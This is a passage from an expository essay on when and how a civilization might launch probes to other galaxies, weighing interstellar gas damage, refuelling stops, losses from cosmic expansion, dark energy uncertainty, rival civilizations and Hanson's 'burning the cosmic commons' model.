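Interstellar gas is a steadier problem, hitting a fast craft head-on as a beam of protons. At γ = 2 the beam delivers 46 kilowatts per square metre, 34 times the strength of sunlight at Earth. A cube one metre across would reach the melting point of iron at γ = 12, but a rod of the same length with a front of one square centimetre would not reach it until γ = 96, because it meets less gas relative to the surface that radiates its heat.

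The protons also damage what they pass through. Lubin, Cohen and Erlikhman calculated in *Radiation Effects from ISM and Cosmic Ray Particle Impacts on Relativistic Spacecraft* (2022) that at 0.2c the protons stop within about 2 millimetres of silicon, so a raised rim weighing 0.2 grams could shield a wafer 10 centimetres wide. At γ = 2 each proton carries about 50 times as much energy and goes much deeper. Sandberg thinks a thick shield or a system for deflecting the particles could protect a spacecraft at moderate speeds.

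The worst stretch of an intergalactic voyage is the way out of the Milky Way, because most of the voyage passes through much emptier space. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that launching the whole fleet from the Sun may not be feasible, and that probes might first have to set up staging points a few thousand parsecs outside the galaxy (a parsec is 3.26 light years). That would add very little time to a journey of billions of years.

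### Coasting and refuelling

A probe coasting between galaxies gradually loses speed relative to the galaxies around it. Because space is expanding, the galaxies it reaches later are moving away from its starting point, so it passes them more slowly. *Can an Infinitely Long Object Fit in an Expanding Universe?* (2020) describes this loss as only a change in the standard of comparison, since no force acts on the probe.

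A slow probe's speed relative to nearby galaxies halves each time space doubles in scale. Each light year it crosses also counts for half as much comoving distance, as it does for light, so the probe covers comoving distance at a quarter of its previous rate. A coasting probe launched at 0.5c therefore gets only about a quarter of the way to the edge of the affectable universe, rather than half.

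Loeb (2022) finds in *Seven Novel Observational Tests of General Relativity* that a craft needs a speed of at least about 3,000 kilometres per second, or 1 percent of c, to coast beyond the Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster of galaxies. Chemical rockets have reached about a hundredth of that speed.

A probe that slows down on its journey can stop and use local material to build a new launcher, which sends on a fresh probe at the original speed. Sandberg reports Armstrong's results for a stop every billion years. At 0.5c, the stops increase the distance a probe can reach by 86 percent, which puts more than six times as many galaxies in reach. At 0.8c, they increase the distance by 60 percent. Stopping more often adds almost nothing. At 0.99c, even continual refuelling would add only about 14 percent, because a probe that fast takes much longer to slow down.

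These figures do not agree with the formula Sandberg gives with them. For a universe expanding exponentially at a rate H, he gives the greatest distance a coasting probe can cover as v₀/H, where v₀ is its launch speed. That limit is correct for a probe that repeatedly accelerates back to its launch speed. A slow coasting probe gets only half as far, which agrees with Loeb's result for the real universe. Armstrong's numbers do not rely on the formula, so the error does not weaken the case for refuelling.

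The stops need not be much of a burden. Only one probe, plus spares, has to continue from each, and suitable places are probably no more than a few hundred million light years apart. Stopping to refuel also supports a common simplification in models of expanding civilizations. For example, Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, assumes that the edge of a settled region advances at a constant speed relative to the galaxies it is passing. Unlike a single coasting probe, a chain of probes that refuels would come close to that.

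### Settling nearby first

A civilization can also collect fuel before the main launch. Sandberg gives the example of two groups racing to a destination 200 light years away. The first has 80 percent of a solar system's resources and leaves at once at 0.83c, arriving after 240 years. The second can reach only 0.55c and would take 361 years. If it instead settles its neighbourhood first and uses all the resources it gathers for one fast launch, it arrives after 214 years, ahead of the first group.

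It wins because the volume it controls grows with the cube of time. If the group expands outwards for t years, the energy available for each probe grows as t³, and the total time to a destination at distance d is

T(t) = t + d/v(t), with γ(t) = 1 + kt³

Here k depends on how fast the group expands, how much matter it finds and how much mass it wants to launch. As in Kennedy's calculation, the total time falls and then rises as the group waits longer. It is shortest if the group gathers matter for about 12 years and then leaves at 0.988c. By then the group holds everything within 6.6 light years, about five solar systems' worth of matter. If it gathered for less than 7 years, it would travel too slowly to win, and if it gathered for more than 40, it would leave too late.

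The formula assumes that the group can use matter as soon as it arrives. Sandberg says he and Armstrong had estimated a delay of about 40 years, and warns that a long delay could make the strategy fail. In his own example, a 40-year delay means the second group arrives after about 254 years and loses, though it still arrives more than a century sooner than if it had left at once. Over a distance of 2 million light years the delay would not matter, since the direct flight at 0.83c takes 400,000 years longer than light.

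More distant targets justify gathering energy for longer, but not much longer. For a target 2 million light years away, ten thousand times as far, the best gathering time rises only from 12 years to about 50. The energy gathered by then could accelerate the probes to a γ of around 350, but at that speed interstellar gas would melt even the thin rod. If heating limited the probes to γ = 12, the group would have all the energy it could use after about 16 years.

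The example also makes energy scarcer than necessary, because its speeds imply that the probes together weigh about as much as a solar system. The 2013 fusion fleet, with two probes for every galaxy in its reach, weighs about 23 billion tonnes, and Mercury is 14 billion times heavier. A civilization sending such a light fleet would already have more energy than its probes could safely use. Gathering fuel first makes sense if the civilization wants to send heavy probes directly to every star or protect its probes with very heavy shields.

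## What waiting costs

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated how many potential lives are lost while people stay on Earth. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, which he estimated has about 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could therefore support 10³⁸ simulated people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. For readers who doubt that a computer can house a person, Bostrom also calculated the loss assuming ten billion biological humans around each star, which is still more than ten trillion lives a second.

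Bostrom ranks safety far above speed, even though these numbers seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what they could support, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because the resources will last more than a billion years and 1 percent of a billion is 10 million.

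The ranking depends on counting people who do not exist yet. Some utilitarians hold a "person-affecting" view, on which only the welfare of people who exist now or will exist anyway matters. For them, the harm of extinction in 2003 would have been that six billion people each lost about 40 years of life. Bostrom considers that a disaster on the scale of poverty or disease, which would not automatically outrank every other concern. He adds that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from space settlement, and thinks it unwise to put the chance below 1 percent. Utilitarians with this view would then care about speed as well as safety, since people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive.

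Discounting the future also weakens the case for safety. Bostrom says the waste from delay would remain enormous under some discounting, but the length of delay worth accepting to reduce risk is more sensitive to the discount rate. If value falls by 0.1 percent for each year of delay, a ten-year delay loses about as much value as an extra percentage point of extinction risk.

### A small share of a large total

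Ord measures the loss as a share of everything within reach. The affectable universe has a radius r of 16.5 billion light years, which shrinks by about one light year a year. Volume grows with the cube of the radius, so the share lost each year is

ΔV/V ≈ 3Δr/r = 3/(16.5 billion) = 1/(5.5 billion)

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. It amounts to about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second.

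The loss from waiting stays small for a very long time. Ord calculates that waiting a million years puts only 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting a hundred million years about 2 percent. The loss grows to about a fifth after a billion years and about four fifths after ten billion.

A civilization that travels more slowly can reach fewer galaxies, but each year of waiting puts nearly the same share of them out of reach at any speed above about 2 percent of the speed of light.

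In *The precipice* (2020), Ord argues that this relative loss is what matters. The expected value of settlement is the chance of success multiplied by the number of galaxies reached and by the value of what happens in each, so a 1 percent improvement in any of these makes up for a 1 percent loss in another, whether the total is a thousand lives or 10³⁸. Absolute numbers matter only in comparisons between settlement and something else, such as the welfare of people today.

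Travellers would take longest to reach the galaxies that drop out of reach first. At a constant fraction of the speed of light, they would reach half of the reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99 percent within 100 billion. A galaxy at the edge of the reachable region would take infinitely long to reach.

Wasted starlight is a small loss too. A star like the Sun shines for about 10 billion years, so a civilization that could use only its light would lose roughly one part in 10 billion for each year it stayed away. One that could also use the star's mass would lose a far smaller share, because stars radiate less than 0.1 percent of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7 percent of its mass as energy, according to Ord.

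The risk of dying out while waiting could easily outweigh these losses. If a civilization on one planet had a one-in-a-million chance of destruction each year, its expected loss from that risk would be about 5,000 times its loss from the galaxies. That is a good reason to settle a few nearby places early, but it does not require an early launch to distant galaxies.

### When more speed is worth the wait

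A delay pays if the later ship arrives first. Sandberg writes this as a rule for a trip of length L. If waiting d years raises the speed from v₁ to v₂, the delay is worthwhile when

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

with distances in light years and speeds as fractions of c. Over a billion light years, a ship travelling at almost c needs to gain only 10⁻⁹ c, or 30 centimetres per second, to justify a year's wait. At half the speed of light, the same gain is worth four years.

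The farther away the target, the longer it is worth waiting for a faster probe. In the 2013 plan by Armstrong and Sandberg, probes travel at 0.8c with fusion brakes and 0.99c with antimatter brakes. For a galaxy a billion light years away, the faster probe would arrive first even if it left 240 million years later. The longest worthwhile wait is 600,000 years for Andromeda, which is 2.5 million light years away, and one year for Alpha Centauri. Going faster than 0.99c would save little more time, since even light would beat a 0.99c probe by only 10 million years over a billion light years.

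Armstrong argued in 2013 that a civilization should therefore wait until it can travel very fast. Starting early saves a few years once, while extra speed keeps saving time throughout a voyage of billions of years. He suggested that even 0.1 percent more speed would be worth waiting a million years for, except on trips to the closest galaxies.

One simple test of this claim is to compare the reachable volume gained from extra speed with the volume lost to delay. If the distance a civilization can reach is proportional to its speed, 0.1 percent more speed adds 0.3 percent to the volume, while a million years' delay removes only 0.02 percent. Waiting therefore gains far more volume than it loses in Armstrong's example. The two effects balance at a delay of about 16.5 million years, which shrinks the reachable radius by 0.1 percent.

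The test assumes a constant speed relative to the galaxies along the way, which in practice requires refuelling stops. Coasting would shorten the reach of slow probes but hardly change the break-even point, because it affects early and late launches almost equally. A more serious limitation is that the test gives a galaxy reached in 90 billion years the same value as one reached in 5 million. Nearby galaxies could supply energy and room for research, and a civilization that waited 16 million years to settle them would lack both in the meantime. The test also assumes that waiting produces a faster ship. Once engines stop improving, further delay only reduces the number of galaxies that can be reached.

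### If dark energy is changing

All these figures assume that dark energy stays constant, and recent measurements have cast some doubt on that. Much of the evidence comes from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps how galaxies cluster at different distances. According to *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025), DESI's data alone favour changing dark energy at 2 sigma, which is weak evidence. *Cosmographic Footprints of Dynamical Dark Energy* (2025) reports 2.8 to 4.2 sigma when cosmologists add observations of exploding stars and the afterglow of the Big Bang, depending on which data they combine. Physicists usually wait for 5 sigma before claiming a discovery.

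*Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reports that a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars also suggests dark energy may be changing. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that the final results of a 20-year galaxy survey do not quite fit the standard model of cosmology either.

What this means for the future depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. Constant dark energy has w = −1, and dark energy stops driving acceleration once w rises above −1/3. The model that DESI's analysts fitted makes w a straight-line function of the scale of space, a, which is 1 today. With the rounded values in *DESI Dark Secrets*, the line is

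w = −1.7 + a

The ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density would pass −1/3 once space had stretched by another 37 percent, in roughly 5 billion years, and then keep rising. Dark energy would fade away and expansion would slow. Light could eventually reach any galaxy, so a later launch would delay settlement without putting any galaxies out of reach. That would strengthen the case for waiting.

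A line fitted to the past is weak support for that conclusion. *ΛCDM* (2025) calls the behaviour surprising, since it would mean that people live just after dark energy appeared and shortly before it disappears. Other models can match much of the same history without such a strange future. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions a remote possibility that the universe will collapse. That would set a deadline, but a distant one would give little reason to hurry. If the collapse were 20 billion years away, a year's delay would use up one part in 20 billion of the time left.

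Cosmic expansion still seems to be accelerating, despite a more radical challenge from researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul, whose 2025 re-analysis cast doubt on any acceleration at all. Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) calls this a false alarm, and Lea's *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe* (2026) also reports that the acceleration is real. One part in 5 billion a year remains a reasonable estimate for now, although nobody can be sure that it will hold for tens of billions of years.

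### Races between neighbours

Waiting is harder to justify when somebody else may get there first. Sandberg considers two groups from the same civilization that start at the same time and place. In his model, claimed resources are safe because a defender could destroy them rather than let an invader have them. The group with more resources then wins everywhere, because it can send probes of the same mass to the same targets and use its extra energy to make the probes faster.

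The weaker group can do better by concentrating on fewer targets. In Sandberg's race over 200 light years, the weaker group has a quarter of its rival's resources and flies at 0.55c against 0.83c. If it put all its launch energy into a quarter of the targets, it would match its rival's speed there. If it chose only a fifth, it would reach 0.87c and win them. The stronger group could also concentrate its energy if it knew which targets to defend, so the weaker one has reason to keep its plans secret or choose targets at random.

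Secrecy also affects the launch date. Under Sandberg's delay rule, both groups should wait while their engines are improving quickly, perhaps until technological maturity. But the weaker group knows it will lose an open race at that point, so it is tempted to launch early and secretly.

By the same rule, the weaker group, travelling at 0.55c, loses about 0.6 years of its lead over a rival at 0.83c for every light year travelled, so a century's head start is gone after 165 light years. By launching early, the group could reach nearby stars first, but not distant galaxies, unless the group used those stars to power a second, faster launch.

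If both groups can reach the highest speed that dust and gas allow, extra energy can't make their probes any faster. Each group can still send more probes, which Sandberg compares to lottery tickets, in the hope that one gets through first. These extra probes could consume any amount of resources.

### Races with aliens

Alien civilizations would affect the choice of targets as well as the timing. If civilizations are scattered at random with density λ, the typical distance between them is about λ^(−1/3). Sandberg advises a civilization to concentrate on targets at roughly that distance, because there is little to claim closer in and another civilization has probably already claimed what lies farther out.

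Suppose one galaxy in a million produces an expanding civilization. With Ord's figure of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light years, these civilizations would typically be about a billion light years apart. If rivals at that distance start now and both sides expand at nearly c, they meet halfway. Each year we delay moves the meeting point half a light year closer to us and shrinks the volume we can settle by three parts in a billion. That is about 16 times the loss from cosmic expansion, but a million years' delay would still lose only 0.3 percent. An extra 0.1 percent of speed would be worth waiting about half a million years, compared with 16.5 million if cosmic expansion were the only source of loss.

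Nobody knows the real density of rival civilizations, so Sandberg recommends spreading the effort over many distances. He also notes that humanity's existence is evidence against a high density of fast expanders, which would probably have taken over the region already. He gives a density below which rivals can be ignored, but it is too high, because his formula would allow about 17 civilizations inside the affectable universe. Ord explains that even a civilization 33 billion light years away could reach some of the same galaxies as us, since each side can cover half the distance.

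### Does the race burn what it reaches?

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argues that competition could shape the whole expansion. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and send out more "seeds". Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, so each system goes to whoever arrives first. If colonists vary in their values and the process lasts long enough, those who maintain the highest average speed will come to dominate the frontier, whatever the first settlers wanted.

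At the leading edge, only one of the seeds launched from each oasis survives to settle another. This makes sturdy seeds extremely valuable. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip, doubling the distance seeds can penetrate would let one in a million survive. Colonists would therefore devote much of their resources to launches, and those who fell behind would hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilizations. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves most of the slow-burning trunks. Yet in two versions of the model, he finds that even these colonists should stay home until local growth slows, much as Kennedy's travellers do.

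Sandberg finds that launching at high speed need not use much of the resources a civilization reaches. The launch energy grows with γ − 1, but the radius from which a civilization must gather fuel grows only with the cube root of that energy. Going from γ = 2 to γ = 100 million would multiply the fuel by 100 million but the radius by only 464. If one solar system can supply the slower launch, 100 million could supply the faster one, and the reachable universe has about 10²² stars. Gas and dust would keep probes well below the higher speed, so the fuel needed in practice should be much less.

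The two results are compatible because Sandberg calculates the resources needed for one planned expansion, while Hanson considers what happens when every colony makes its own plans. Sandberg's plan sends probes directly to distant galaxies, so selection has few generations in which to favour reckless colonists. But he acknowledges that competitors at the speed limit might burn any amount of fuel on extra probes, and that a civilization spread over such distances could no longer enforce rules. In a later paper by Hanson (2008), the outcome also depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If coordination matters this much, delaying a launch to agree on rules is worthwhile, since nobody can recall the probes afterwards.

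### Saving resources for a colder universe

Rules about consumption would matter even more if resources became more useful with age. Sandberg warns that using them too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰. The figure comes from Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. They start from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T takes at least

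E = kT ln 2

of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid most erasures, but they still have to erase bits to correct errors. The cosmic background radiation is now at 2.7 kelvin and will cool to about 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A civilization that wanted to compute as much as possible should therefore gather its resources, sleep until the universe is cold and only then start work.

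Gaining the full factor would require hardware that works at such temperatures, which may be impossible to build. Sandberg and colleagues suggest 10⁻⁸ kelvin as another possible starting point, because below that temperature quantum effects replace heat as the main cause of errors. Starting there would still give a gain of about 270 million.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, object that the argument assumes computers must dump their disorder into the background radiation, when today's universe has many other places to put it. An engine between a hot body and a cold one can power the erasures and move the disorder into the cold body without releasing heat to the sky. The number of erasures possible depends on how far the two bodies are from equilibrium, and waiting for the sky to cool does not increase it.

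They conclude that waiting for colder conditions would benefit a civilization only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it all to one temperature. Until then, it has somewhere other than the sky to put its disorder. Computing before that point sacrifices the later gain only if the civilization lets its heat escape.

This is a strong objection to sleeping through the present era, but it gives no reason to launch later. Stars that no one has reached constantly radiate heat into a sky that is still warm, so a civilization that wants to save resources for the colder future must first reach them. Sandberg and colleagues also expected civilizations to expand before they slept. A factor of 10³⁰ would multiply the value of every galaxy equally, so a year's delay would still lose the same fraction, one part in 5 billion.
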